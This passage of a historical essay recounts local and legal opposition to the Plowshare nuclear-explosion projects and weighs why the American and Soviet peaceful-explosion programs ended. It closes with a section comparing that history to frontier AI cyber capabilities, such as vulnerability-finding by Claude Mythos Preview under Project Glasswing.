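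This reply works better for gas wells than for harbors. The 32-minute figure comes from tests buried deeply enough to contain the explosion, after the AEC had stopped digging craters. Sedan's estimated thyroid doses were far higher, and the AEC knew about them only because one of its staff questioned the monitoring. The reply also depends on measuring the right source of exposure. Readings beside a highway did not measure the dose a family got from its cow's milk, or the dose hunters got from living on caribou.

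The Office of Technology Assessment added that people who accept the risks of smoking or skydiving may still reject a much smaller risk that somebody else imposes on them. It thought an acceptable level of risk could be set only by weighing the risk against the benefit. The AEC had set the same test for nuclear gas production in its environmental statement for Rio Blanco. By that standard, even 1 percent of background radiation was hard to defend, because the people of western Colorado were asked to accept it for gas that nobody ever sold.

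## What local and national opposition stopped

Five Plowshare projects faced well-known opposition campaigns. Chariot, Ketch and Wagon Wheel never took place, while Rulison and Rio Blanco did. This does not show that opponents stopped the first three, because most proposed projects failed anyway. For example, HistoryNet reports that the study for Carryall, the railroad and highway cut in California, estimated that nuclear excavation would cost over a third less than ordinary digging. But the railroad and the state wanted to open the pass by 1969, the AEC wanted more tests first, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty cast doubt on any large excavation. The partners abandoned the project in September 1966.

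Opponents had the most influence where the sponsors still needed something from somebody else.

| Project | Site | What the sponsors still needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chariot | Public land in Alaska | The President's approval | The AEC put it off in 1962 |
| Ketch | State forest in Pennsylvania | A lease from the state | The company withdrew in 1968 |
| Rulison | Private land in Colorado | No state approval | Exploded in 1969 |
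| Rio Blanco | Colorado, partly on public land | A state water pollution permit | Exploded in 1973 |
| Wagon Wheel | Federal land in Wyoming | Federal money | Never funded |

### Point Hope and the Alaska biologists

The people of Point Hope knew about the evacuations after the 1954 bomb test at Bikini. They set up a village council and wrote letters about the radiation hazard from the proposed Chariot harbor. They also questioned the AEC's right to use land where they hunted caribou. Pell recounts that at a meeting in March 1960, Kitty Kinneeveauk told the AEC's representatives that they would not like to see their own homeland "blasted by some other people".

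Teller told the economist George Rogers that he wanted to give the villagers the chance to become coal miners and was not interested in "preserving the Eskimo as a hunter."

According to Distillations, the villagers found allies in a national association for American Indian affairs, other Inupiat communities, and the biologists and conservationists who founded the Alaska Conservation Society in 1960. Some of the biologists were studying the area under contracts with the AEC, the agency they were criticizing. Two of them, William Pruitt and Leslie Viereck, lost their posts at the University of Alaska. Cutterlight's *November Light, Old Tikigaq and Project Chariot* (2013), a personal blog post, reports that the university's president fired them for speaking out.

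Opposition from Alaskans and their scientific allies probably made it easier for the AEC to drop Chariot, a project it no longer much needed. HistoryNet credits them with killing it by the summer of 1962, but the dates suggest a more limited role. Until September 1961, the testing moratorium would have prevented the explosion whatever Alaskans wanted. Less than a year later, Sedan gave the AEC a large crater to study on its own test site. By then Chariot had no commercial purpose, and biologists had found that fallout was reaching people through caribou meat. The opposition's clearest achievement was making the AEC study the Chariot site before any explosion there.

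### Project Ketch

Ketch was a plan to make a gas storage cavern with a 24-kiloton explosion about 1,000 meters beneath Sproul State Forest in Pennsylvania. Opponents had a better opportunity there because Columbia Gas needed a lease from the state to begin work.

The Pennsylvania Geological Survey's *Pennsylvania Geology* (2017) reports that when Nunzio Palladino, Penn State's dean of engineering, heard of the idea in 1966, he reacted with "My God, right here in Pennsylvania." The public learned of it from a newspaper in February 1967, after the company and the AEC had been discussing it for about three years.

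Krygier (1998) studied the sponsors' correspondence and found that the AEC wanted no restrictions on its operations except those it imposed on itself. A state legal assistant noted that the AEC seemed reluctant to accept responsibility for damage. In August 1967 Governor Raymond Shafer approved only the first phase, an evaluation of the site, and reserved the right to refuse the rest.

The sponsors then had trouble explaining what Pennsylvania would gain from Ketch. They first presented it as a technical experiment with few economic benefits for the area. When residents asked why they should accept it, the sponsors promised permanent jobs and cheap gas. Other residents replied that they did not want the additional explosions, roads and pipelines that development would bring. The sponsors answered that the area was too remote for more caverns and that they would build those elsewhere. The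 Renovo Daily Record reported in a headline that a successful Ketch would employ two to four men.

Opponents pointed out that the area was ten times as densely populated as the land around the nuclear test sites in Nevada and New Mexico, and that 300 hunting cabins stood next to the site. They also romanticized the forest as untouched, although loggers had stripped much of the region before the 1920s and young men in a government work camp had restored it in the 1930s.

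The county's central labor union presented a petition with 4,600 signatures, and a group called People Against Ketch organized a caravan to the site. At a public forum at Penn State in April 1968, the audience asked questions for more than three and a half hours. A Penn State engineering professor wrote in a note that the objections seemed to come from "fear of the unknown". Devlin (2014) gives much of the credit for the campaign to Judith Johnsrud, who later fought the licensing of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

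Columbia withdrew in early July, within three months of the forum. Its letter to the governor gave no reasons, but one may have been technical. Ketch's feasibility depended heavily on the results of Gasbuggy, where groundwater had filled an estimated 10 percent of the space created by the explosion and tritium had contaminated the gas.

Even so, opposition was probably the main reason Columbia Gas left Pennsylvania. Its head later said, "We tried to sell Ketch to the people," but found "something mystical" about their hostility. The letter also fits this explanation, because the company gave up the site unconditionally while saying only that it was reevaluating the project. But Columbia never tried elsewhere, which suggests that local hostility was not its only problem.

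### Rulison in court

Rulison's opponents had no lease to block because the Austral Oil Company already had the rights to the land, so they asked a federal court to stop the explosion. The court refused, an appeals court agreed, and the explosion went ahead in September 1969. The lawsuits and the weather contributed to several delays.

The opponents then tried to stop the company from burning off the gas, which would release radioactive tritium and krypton-85. Arraj (1970), in *Crowther v. Seaborg*, ruled together on three lawsuits, one each from landowners, a coalition of conservation groups, and the local district attorney.

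Arraj, the chief judge of the federal district court in Colorado, first had to decide who could sue. The AEC's lawyers argued that the plaintiffs were in the same position as any other resident of Colorado. Arraj disagreed, because the landowners' property was about 3.5 to 30 miles from the well and they claimed that the gas threatened their health. He also allowed the conservation groups to sue on behalf of the public. He dismissed the district attorney's case because the attorney had shown no personal stake in it.

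The AEC's defense also raised the question of whether judges could review its decisions at all. Arraj accepted that Congress had left the details of safety to the agency's discretion. But he wrote that the AEC also had nearly all the expertise, so courts had to keep its discretion from becoming "a citadel impregnable to challenge by the concerned public".

The plaintiffs did much worse on the evidence. A medical expert for the defense testified that nobody would receive more than 0.0025 rem from the burning (a rem is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for the radiation's effect on the body), about the dose from the sun during two weeks at a high ski resort in Colorado. The official limit for an exposed population was an average of 0.17 rem a year, 68 times as much. Arthur Tamplin, a Livermore biophysicist who testified against the standards, wanted to cut the limit by a factor of ten, which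 would still have left it far above the predicted dose.

Arraj therefore let the burning go ahead. He refused to decide whether the gas was worth the risk, which he considered a question for Congress. But he approved burning only at that well and warned that any further explosions in the field would need to be judged separately. He also kept control of the case and ordered the AEC to send its monitoring data to the court and the state health department.

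The opponents failed to stop Rulison, but they established that neighbors and conservation groups could challenge the AEC in court. According to News From The States, Richard Lamm, one of the conservation groups' lawyers, helped found Citizens for Colorado's Future, which persuaded voters to turn down the Winter Olympics two years after the Rulison case. The organization then went to court over Rio Blanco.

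### Rio Blanco and the environmental law

By the time of Rio Blanco, the AEC had to explain its plans in public. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to publish a statement of the environmental effects of any major project and invite comments on it. The act did not require agencies to choose the safest option or obtain local consent.

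Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Rio Blanco Goes Ahead Despite Environmental Challenges* (1973) reports that the AEC answered two rounds of public comments in detail, although the journal thought the answers might be justifications for a decision the AEC had already made. Critics worried less about the experiment than about full development, which could take 400 to 1,400 explosions across the Rocky Mountain region over about 35 years. When they pressed the AEC on hydraulic fracturing, it admitted that gas prices high enough to justify nuclear explosions would probably justify large-scale fracturing too.

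Environmental groups considered suing over the impact statement but decided against it. The case would have needed many expensive technical experts, and the AEC insisted that it had not committed to anything beyond this one experiment. Many critics also expected the experiment to fail. They thought a public failure would prevent hundreds of later explosions, and that this justified a little environmental damage.

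Citizens for Colorado's Future and other groups challenged the state permit that allowed radioactive waste to enter underground water. A state judge upheld the permit on 14 May 1973, three days before the explosion, and the groups had neither the time nor the money to appeal. But the judge also found that an agreement between Colorado and the AEC gave the state authority over such discharges. This gave opponents of larger projects a useful precedent, though the AEC could change the agreement on its own.

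Wyoming Almanac's *Project Wagon Wheel* reports that people living near Rio Blanco also seemed to favor the project there, and that a county commissioner complained about politicians who listened instead to "so-called experts" from as far away as Connecticut. The explosion caused more than $30,000 in property damage.

### The vote against Wagon Wheel

In the much larger Wagon Wheel project, the AEC and the El Paso Natural Gas Company wanted to fire five 100-kiloton explosives a few minutes apart in one well in Sublette County, Wyoming. The county's biggest town, Pinedale, had about 950 people.

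El Paso presented the idea at public meetings in 1969, but few people objected until 1971, when Representative Teno Roncalio asked for details and the local newspaper printed the company's long reply. According to the American Heritage Center's *Wyoming’s Nuclear Response to Project Plowshare* (2022), residents learned that success could bring more than a hundred nuclear wells and 15,000 to 20,000 people to the area. A group of them formed the Wagon Wheel Information Committee.

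The environmental law helped this committee more than it had helped the critics of Rio Blanco. In January 1972 the AEC sent its draft impact statement to the libraries in Pinedale and Big Piney, where residents quickly borrowed the copies. They read that the test would burn off three billion cubic feet of radioactive gas. El Paso could have stored the gas instead, but said this would double its costs. One rancher objected that nobody in the area could afford to buy feed for 325 days of burning. Wyoming's wildlife agency called the statement's sections on fish and wildlife "wholly inadequate".

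More than 600 people attended a meeting in March. The committee sent the AEC its comments, but according to *The Wagon Wheel Project*, an online history, the agency never answered them or included them in the final statement. When Teller came to Wyoming in September to defend the project, he said of Senator Gale McGee, who had criticized it, "The Russians don't let their Senator McGees write idiotic letters."

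El Paso had promised not to go ahead if local people were opposed. Denver Public Library's newspaper index records a report of this promise in April 1972. State law did not allow an official ballot on the question, so the committee held its own poll on presidential election day in November. The sheriff's department collected the ballots and four ministers counted them. The result was 970 against (about 72 percent), 279 in favor and 105 undecided. The poll drew 78 percent of the people who voted in the general election.

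Philip Randolph, who directed the project for El Paso, called the poll "premature". He said the committee had spread misleading information and that the company had not yet decided whether to do the project, so its promise did not yet apply. Someone at his press conference asked why there was a 19,000-foot hole if the project did not exist.

In February 1973, officials at the Department of the Interior told a delegation of residents in Washington that the Bureau of Land Management, which had leased the site to El Paso, could not stop the project. Congress could stop it by refusing to fund it. Roncalio had tried and failed to cut the funding in 1972, but had since joined the congressional committee on atomic energy. His main argument was about money, and it was easy to make after Gasbuggy and Rulison.

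That April, the AEC wrote to the committee that the President's budget for fiscal year 1974 contained no money for Wagon Wheel or for developing explosives that could fire in sequence. The test therefore could not take place before late 1977. A year later the AEC moved the earliest date to fiscal year 1979. It never canceled Wagon Wheel, and the Information Committee did not disband until 2006.

The American Heritage Center concludes that Wyoming residents could not have stopped Wagon Wheel by themselves but delayed it until other experiments gave poor results. This explains the later years better than the first refusal of funds, which came in a budget the President presented before the Rio Blanco explosion. The same budget included no request for further stages of Rio Blanco, although most local people there favored the project. The administration therefore seems to have been losing interest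 in nuclear gas production generally. Opposition in Wyoming may have contributed to this, but Wagon Wheel also needed explosives that did not yet exist.

In 1974, massive hydraulic fracturing also failed in El Paso's test well, though it later succeeded in nearby gas fields.

### Colorado's constitutional amendment

On 5 November 1974, Colorado's voters added an article to the state constitution. The article, *Nuclear Detonations* (1974), forbids anyone to set off a nuclear explosive in the state, or to put one in the ground for that purpose, unless voters have first approved that detonation in a statewide election. It also requires certification that somebody will cover any damage.

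Ballotpedia's *Colorado Amendment 10, Prohibit Nuclear Device Detonation Initiative (1974)* gives the result as 399,818 votes to 291,284, just under 58 percent in favor. *Citizen Initiative Process Allows Coloradans to Go Nuclear, or Not* (Chapman, 2024) notes that voters approved all ten constitutional measures that day, so they may have been inclined to approve measures in general. They also elected Lamm governor.

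The amendment came almost eighteen months after Plowshare's last explosion, so it did not stop any imminent project. It would have seriously hindered full development of the gas fields, because sponsors would have had to win a statewide vote for every detonation. But Colorado may not have been able to enforce it against a federal agency, because the judge in the Rio Blanco case had based the state's authority on its agreement with the AEC and had not settled the broader constitutional question.

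### Delay, cost and company partners

Delay was the opponents' most useful tactic, but it worked only because the technology was disappointing. If Rulison and Rio Blanco had produced plenty of cheap gas, a few years' delay would have strengthened El Paso's case, especially once the energy crisis began. The American Heritage Center thinks projects like Wagon Wheel would then probably have gone ahead, whatever nearby residents wanted.

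Opposition also made the work more expensive and less attractive to companies. HistoryNet reports that companies complained about costly lawsuits, publicity that made them look like monsters, and as many as 300 regulatory bodies that could weigh in on a single project. They also complained about the AEC's inaccurate budgets. Nobody seems to have calculated how much of the extra cost came from opponents. For gas projects it hardly mattered, because Gasbuggy had been far too expensive even with little local resistance.

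Several other projects, such as Sloop and Aquarius, ended when a company or government decided they cost too much. Ketch is the best example of local people stopping a project, because Columbia still wanted a lease and the state could refuse it. But Gasbuggy had given the company other reasons to reconsider.

By 1976 government specialists treated public opposition and weak commercial appeal as equally important problems. The official who told a conference that nuclear fracturing was not commercially attractive added that public acceptance had never been favorable and was now "downright hostile". He cited the "voluminous environmental statements" as an example of the difficulty.

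### The Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement

Soviet citizens had no comparable chance to object until the late 1980s, when the government began to allow more criticism. In February 1989, after underground weapons tests leaked radioactive gas at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, the Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov called for an end to testing there. He founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, named in solidarity with opponents of the American test site. More than a million people signed its appeals.

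The Soviet Union set off its last nuclear explosion at Semipalatinsk that October, and Kazakhstan's president closed the site in August 1991. The movement targeted weapons testing, although Chagan, the first Soviet peaceful explosion, had also taken place at the site. The movement could not have ended the peaceful program, whose last explosion was in September 1988, five months before Suleimenov's appeal.

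## Why the American and Soviet programs ended when they did

The last Plowshare explosion was in May 1973, and the last in the Soviet program was in September 1988. Both countries had signed the same test ban treaty, and their engineers faced similar problems with unstable slopes and contaminated gas. Comparing the two programs helps separate five possible reasons they ended: the treaty, the evidence about fallout, public opposition, poor economics, and the loss of a patron (an official or agency powerful enough to keep a program going).

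### The testing pause of 1958 to 1961

The first legal obstacle was a voluntary pause in testing. Burr and Montford trace it to March 1958, when the Soviet Union announced it was stopping its nuclear tests, putting pressure on Washington to respond. In August, Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries carried out more tests in September and October, before talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October.

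Plowshare's scientists set off chemical explosions during the pause. The U.S. Department of Energy lists 122 detonations in one series, Toboggan, which studied how to dig ditches. In October 1960 an experiment called Scooter used 500 tons of TNT to make a crater 94 meters across. The AEC postponed the Chariot harbor to the spring of 1962, and Plowshare's supporters worried that Congress might cut the budget.

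In Geneva, the two sides came fairly close to a test ban that allowed peaceful explosions. Nordyke describes an American proposal of January 1959 that each country deposit a stockpile of existing devices, under international monitoring, before the ban took effect. Each country could use these for peaceful projects, or use newer devices if it let the other side inspect them. The Soviets demanded blueprints and an equal number of explosions for each side. The second demand would have let them block Western projects by carrying out none themselves. Later that year the United States announced an agreement in principle, and in March 1961 it accepted full inspection of the devices. A treaty on these terms would have kept Plowshare legal, though probably only with designs the United States was willing to reveal.

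The talks produced no such treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. Gnome took place that December. A complete halt of almost three years had delayed Plowshare without ending it.

### The rule on debris crossing a border

The Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect on 10 October 1963. The next day the AEC fired Tornillo, an underground test of a Plowshare excavation device. Twenty-three of Plowshare's 27 tests took place after the treaty came into force.

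Cratering explosions were harder to reconcile with the treaty, which forbids an underground explosion if it causes "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country responsible. Read literally, this rules out even a trace of debris abroad. According to Nordyke, the AEC considered an explosion lawful unless debris reached another country in "amounts sufficient to establish that such contamination resulted from a recent test". The word "recent" mattered because earlier weapons tests had left old fallout almost everywhere. To prove a violation, a neighboring country would have needed to find an isotope such as iodine-131, which largely decays within a couple of months.

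The AEC probably followed a rule in its tests that was closer to Nordyke's version than to the looser one in Pell, which relied on radiation standards. The fear that neighbors might detect debris from Sulky would not have mattered under a health standard. A canal would have needed the looser rule.

The AEC's main response was to reduce the fission in its explosives. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' interview *Ernest Graves*, Graves, an Army officer who directed the Nuclear Cratering Group at Livermore, called the treaty "the first major setback" for excavation. Supporters of excavation replied that they could make the devices so clean that no detectable radioactivity would cross a border. Graves thought this claim "was really stretching credibility" but said the government accepted it because of the canal.

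He believed that the Panama project could not have complied with the treaty, and he and his colleagues hoped that cleaner devices would persuade other countries to change the rules. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, had already told the Senate during its hearings on the treaty that digging such a canal would require renegotiating the agreement. In 1964 the White House asked about the prospects for international approval. The U.S. State Department's reply, *International Approval of Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Applications*, listed amending the treaty as one of two possible routes, but the treaty's members never adopted an amendment.

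Meanwhile, the five crater tests that followed the treaty had a combined yield of about 42 kilotons, less than half of Sedan's. The AEC planned two more, Sturtevant and Yawl, to collect data for the canal, but never fired them.

### How strictly the two sides applied the rule

The Soviet Union began its program under the same treaty, which its Chagan explosion appears to have broken in January 1965. When the United States complained, the Soviet government replied that the leak was too small for any fallout to have left the country. That same month its ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complained about an American experiment with a nuclear reactor. According to the source notes in the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, he suggested that both events might have been accidents, although the Soviets had set off Chagan deliberately to make a crater.

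In April, two weeks after Palanquin, Dobrynin delivered another complaint, this time about a Plowshare experiment. Seaborg suspected the complaint was political, perhaps meant to prepare for talks about problems both countries' peaceful programs faced. Each government had some reason to be lenient, since a strict reading of the treaty would also restrict its own tests. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" that spared both sides public criticism over possible violations.

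The United States and Sweden protested when they detected debris from Taiga, the canal experiment of 1971. The Soviets had begun technical talks with Plowshare's scientists two years earlier, partly hoping to replace the detection rule with radiation safety limits. Nordyke notes that the Russian text of the treaty was already more permissive than the English one, though probably not permissive enough to allow the Pechora canal. The American and Soviet governments never agreed on a new rule. The last Soviet excavation experiments, two attempts to build dams, took place in late 1974.

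The treaty therefore made a large canal very hard to carry out lawfully, but it did not stop either country from testing the method.

### Plowshare ended without a ban

By the early 1970s Plowshare was mainly trying to produce natural gas with contained explosions, which the treaty allowed. The 1976 treaty would have allowed them too, since they were far below its yield limit. No treaty in force banned Plowshare when it ended, whether one dates its end to 1975 or 1977.

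Official accounts give other reasons for the American program's end. The Department of Energy, which dates it to 30 June 1975, says nobody could prove that the country's energy needs justified such elaborate procedures. It also cites worries about tritium and a lack of support from the public and Congress. Livermore's *Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes* attributes the end to waning industrial interest and public concern about the environment. These explanations are compatible, but they do not establish which problem was decisive.

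The Johnson administration at first required companies to cover half the field costs of an industrial experiment. After Gasbuggy it raised the share to 90 percent, which Nordyke says significantly discouraged industry. A company that expected large profits might still have accepted those terms, but it had to decide whether it trusted the forecasts enough to pay most of the money in advance.

Plowshare may also have lost support at the top of the AEC. James Schlesinger, an economist, replaced Seaborg as chairman in August 1971. Nordyke credits Schlesinger with first identifying the problem of how many sites peaceful explosions would need. Rio Blanco was the only Plowshare explosion after Schlesinger arrived. The AEC's abolition in January 1975 came too late to explain why the explosions stopped, but it may have made the program easier to close formally.

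### The Soviet moratoria

The Soviet program had uses that worked, and ministries kept ordering explosions, but its leaders were willing to give it up in exchange for a ban on nuclear weapons tests.

This first became clear in 1977, during talks with the United States and Britain on a complete test ban. The chief Soviet negotiator, Igor Morokhov, was a leading advocate of peaceful explosions. One night he and his deputy privately suggested three ways to keep them. Each superpower could use the other's devices, each could open its designs to the other, or the two could develop and build them together. The Americans paid little attention. Within two weeks Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would suspend peaceful explosions for as long as a complete ban lasted. Petros'yants, Morokhov's superior, soon took over the delegation.

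The talks failed over other issues, so the promise never took effect. The Soviet Union set off two more explosions in the Butane oil field in 1980, for example, and used others for seismic sounding and storage. But Brezhnev had offered to stop an active program when the United States had no peaceful explosions left to give up in return.

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped the explosions without waiting for a treaty. In 1985 he began an 18-month moratorium on weapons tests to encourage a worldwide ban, and the Soviet Union also stopped its peaceful explosions. The United States did not join. The Soviet Union later resumed both kinds of explosion and carried out its last peaceful one on 6 September 1988. A second moratorium began on 19 October 1989. The Soviet Union broke it with one weapons test a year later but never resumed peaceful explosions.

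Nordyke dates the Soviet program's end to the 1989 moratorium, but by then the country had gone more than thirteen months without a peaceful explosion. The moratorium may therefore have made permanent a halt that had already begun. Slavskiy, the minister who had championed the work, had left office in 1986. Storage caverns at Astrakhan were shrinking, and Russian newspapers were starting to report on the explosions. Each of these changes could have reduced demand for further explosions, but it is unclear whether the ministries had planned any for 1989.

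### The ban of 1996

Governments agreed on a complete ban only after both programs had ended. When the five recognized nuclear powers began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in January 1994, the United States, Britain and France wanted it to ban peaceful explosions, although France had studied possible uses for them in the early 1970s. Russia accepted this but did not push for it.

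China demanded an exemption, although Nordyke writes that it had never shown any interest in such explosions. On 6 June 1996 it dropped the demand and asked for a later conference to reconsider the question. All five countries signed the treaty that September.

Article VIII of the treaty contains the compromise. Members are to hold a review conference ten years after the treaty enters into force, unless a majority decides otherwise. Any member can ask the conference to consider allowing underground explosions for peaceful purposes. If every member agrees, the conference must start work on an amendment that would allow them while ruling out any military benefit. The amendment would need a majority of the members in favor and none against. A single country could therefore block the change at either stage, and the drafters would have to find a way to rule out military benefit, which negotiators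 had failed to do since 1958.

The ten years have not begun, because the treaty is still not in force, as the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* notes. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The treaty came too late to end either program, but it has made a revival harder. In the 1990s some Russian scientists proposed using nuclear explosions to seal radioactive waste in melted rock. They estimated that one 100-kiloton explosion could dispose of up to 200 tons of waste for about $20 million. Nordyke thought the idea might have technical merit but saw little determination to overcome the political obstacles, which included the new treaty.

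### A harbor at Cape Keraudren

Most Plowshare projects faced several obstacles at once. A planned harbor in Western Australia is a better test of the economic explanation because it had strong political support and little public opposition.

The United States first offered to deepen the port of Geraldton in 1964, according to Quekett's *Untold History*. By early calculations, the work would have taken about 50 nuclear explosions, and officials saw the test ban treaty as the main barrier. Charles Court, then Western Australia's minister for industrial development, later said the method was impractical near an established town.

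By 1969 attention had moved to Cape Keraudren, a remote site about 130 kilometers from Port Hedland, where Sentinel Mining needed a port by the end of 1970 to export iron ore. In *Australian Plans for Cape Keraudren Feasibility Study*, Fairbairn (1969), the minister for national development, described a plan to fire five 200-kiloton explosives together to make a harbor for ships of up to about 150,000 tons. The harbor would be about 1,800 meters long and 90 to 120 meters deep. The combined yield of one megaton would have been almost ten times Sedan's.

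Craig Hosmer, an American congressman who promoted the project, put its total cost at $9 million to $13 million. A local newspaper reported that dredging a channel and building a long jetty would take two years and cost twice as much. Hosmer also told President Johnson that the harbor would provide experience for the new canal in Central America.

The state's premier, David Brand, called the plan a "golden opportunity to allow them to experiment to our benefit". Within days of President Nixon's inauguration, a newspaper reported that he had authorized a feasibility study. Public opposition seemed muted, according to Hassan's *Operation Plowshare*, although one local council objected and a nearby landowner worried that his insurance would not cover nuclear damage. *The Instant Harbour*, a New Zealand newspaper editorial, called the benefits "open to question" and some contamination unavoidable.

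The treaty would have been a serious problem later. Booker (1969), in *Submission from Booker to Hasluck*, advised Australia's external affairs minister that an explosion beneath the seabed might count as one under water, which the treaty banned outright. Australian territory also extended only three miles from the coast, so debris would not have had to travel far to break the rule on borders. Booker suggested three possible solutions:

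- a private understanding with the Soviet Union, which might offend other members of the treaty
- an understanding among all 89 members, which would take a long time
- an arrangement under Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Australia had not yet signed

The government planned to deal with these questions after the feasibility study.

It never had to, because nobody would pay for a large part of the study. Sentinel had expected Plowshare to pay for both the study and the explosions. The company's manager said it might have contributed if the iron ore market had looked better and reports on a plan to upgrade low-grade ore had been more encouraging. At the end of March 1969, the partners put the project off indefinitely.

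This supports the economic explanation, even though published estimates put the cost of nuclear digging at half that of dredging. The harbor at Cape Keraudren was not valuable enough for the company to risk money on the study, and the prospect of useful data for a canal did not persuade the AEC to pay the rest. But the treaty might have stopped the harbor even if the money had been available.

### Comparing the causes

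If one cause had been enough to end both programs, it should also explain why the Soviet program lasted fifteen years longer than the American one.

| Cause | Prediction for Plowshare | Prediction for the Soviet program | Where the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1963 treaty | Digging stops, but gas experiments continue | Digging stops, but contained explosions continue | The United States made craters until 1968 and the Soviet Union until the 1970s. American gas experiments ended although they were legal |
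| Evidence about fallout | The program ends after bad measurements become public | The program survives while the measurements are secret | Plowshare continued for almost eleven years after Sedan |
| Public opposition | Opponents prevent further explosions | The program continues until people can protest | Rulison and Rio Blanco went ahead. The last Soviet explosion came before the mass protests of 1989 |
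| Poor economics | The program ends when digging and gas fail to pay | Failed uses end, while useful ones continue | All Soviet uses stopped at once in 1985, including those the ministries still wanted |
| Loss of a patron | The program ends when the AEC loses interest or power | The program ends when its advocates lose influence | The AEC closed after Plowshare's last explosion. Soviet explosions continued after Morokhov lost his post and resumed after Slavskiy left |

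Poor economics best explains the end of Plowshare. The law still allowed contained explosions, and opponents had failed to stop Rulison or Rio Blanco. Public opposition probably brought the end sooner, but an industry that was making money would have resisted it much more strongly.

The treaty and the fallout evidence explain the end of excavation better than the end of the gas projects. Cratering explosions released radioactivity that neighboring countries could measure, and the treaty made those measurements a diplomatic problem. Even so, American excavation research lasted until the canal commission was finishing its work in 1970. In the Soviet Union, excavation experiments ended after the slopes at Taiga collapsed, but the canal stayed in official plans. Academics and officials later objected to the environmental effects of sending Arctic water south, objections that would also have applied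 to a canal dug with ordinary machines. By the mid-1980s the government had largely abandoned such plans.

The strongest explanation for the end of the Soviet program as a whole is that its leaders wanted a ban on weapons tests and accepted that peaceful explosions would have to stop as well. All peaceful explosions stopped during the 1985 moratorium and resumed when it ended. If poor economics had been the main cause, the ministries would probably have dropped uses one at a time, as they did with excavation. Weak economics may have made the leaders' decision easier, since most uses had alternatives and several had disappointed the ministries that ordered them.

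Graves said in his interview that there was "no question" that Livermore's civilian scientists conceived Plowshare as a way to assure continued testing. His recollection, like the memos of 1958, is useful evidence about why the program began, but it does not explain why it ended in the 1970s, when weapons tests were continuing in Nevada.

Two programs are too few to measure how much each of the five causes contributed. The causes also affected one another. Fear of fallout helped produce the treaty, which made cleaner explosives necessary. Developing them took years, during which geologists found the unstable shales in Panama. Opposition added legal and environmental work to the gas projects, while poor results gave opponents a better argument in Congress. Even if the economics decided the matter in the end, they might have been better without the treaty or the protests.

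The two programs were not independent either. Nordyke thinks Slavskiy undoubtedly knew about Plowshare, and Soviet scientists may have proposed nuclear explosives for the Pechora canal partly to compete with American plans for Panama. If they did, the American decision in 1970 not to rely on nuclear digging could have weakened the Soviet project too, and the failures of the two canals would not be separate pieces of evidence.

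## AI capabilities defended by their civilian uses

AI companies also defend dangerous capabilities by pointing to their civilian uses. The argument mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Training these models to write software, reason about problems and carry out long tasks can also make them good at hacking or biology.

People sometimes defend a single AI skill, such as finding flaws in software, by pointing to its civilian uses. A broader argument is that frontier models as a whole are worth their risks because of what they will do for science and medicine. The narrower argument is easier to check because some of the benefits have already appeared.

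### Finding flaws in software

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker crash a program, steal data or take over a machine. It had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

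Anthropic gave the model to eleven large organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. The organizations were supposed to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic reasoned that "the same capabilities that make AI models dangerous in the wrong hands" also make them invaluable for repairing software.

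An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, assesses these skills separately. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead.

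The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

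The clearest improvement was therefore in writing exploits, a skill that attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders benefit from it too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how serious it is. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages for defenders were probably fewer false alarms and a better idea of which flaws to fix first. A developer that removed the model's ability to write exploits would lose some of the benefit to defenders.

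Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, with the largest gains in multi-step simulated attacks. In May 2026, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* reported a calmer view from the security industry. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, valued the model for scanning large amounts of code quickly and reducing false alarms. But another person in the article said it needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, so people with less expertise could use it.

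Doubts about the model's abilities weaken both sides of the argument. If it was not much better at hacking than its predecessors, it was both less dangerous and less useful for securing software.

### Fixing what the model found

Anthropic's May follow-up, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Six independent security firms did most of the checking.

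| Flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All flaws that the model reported | 23,019 |
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
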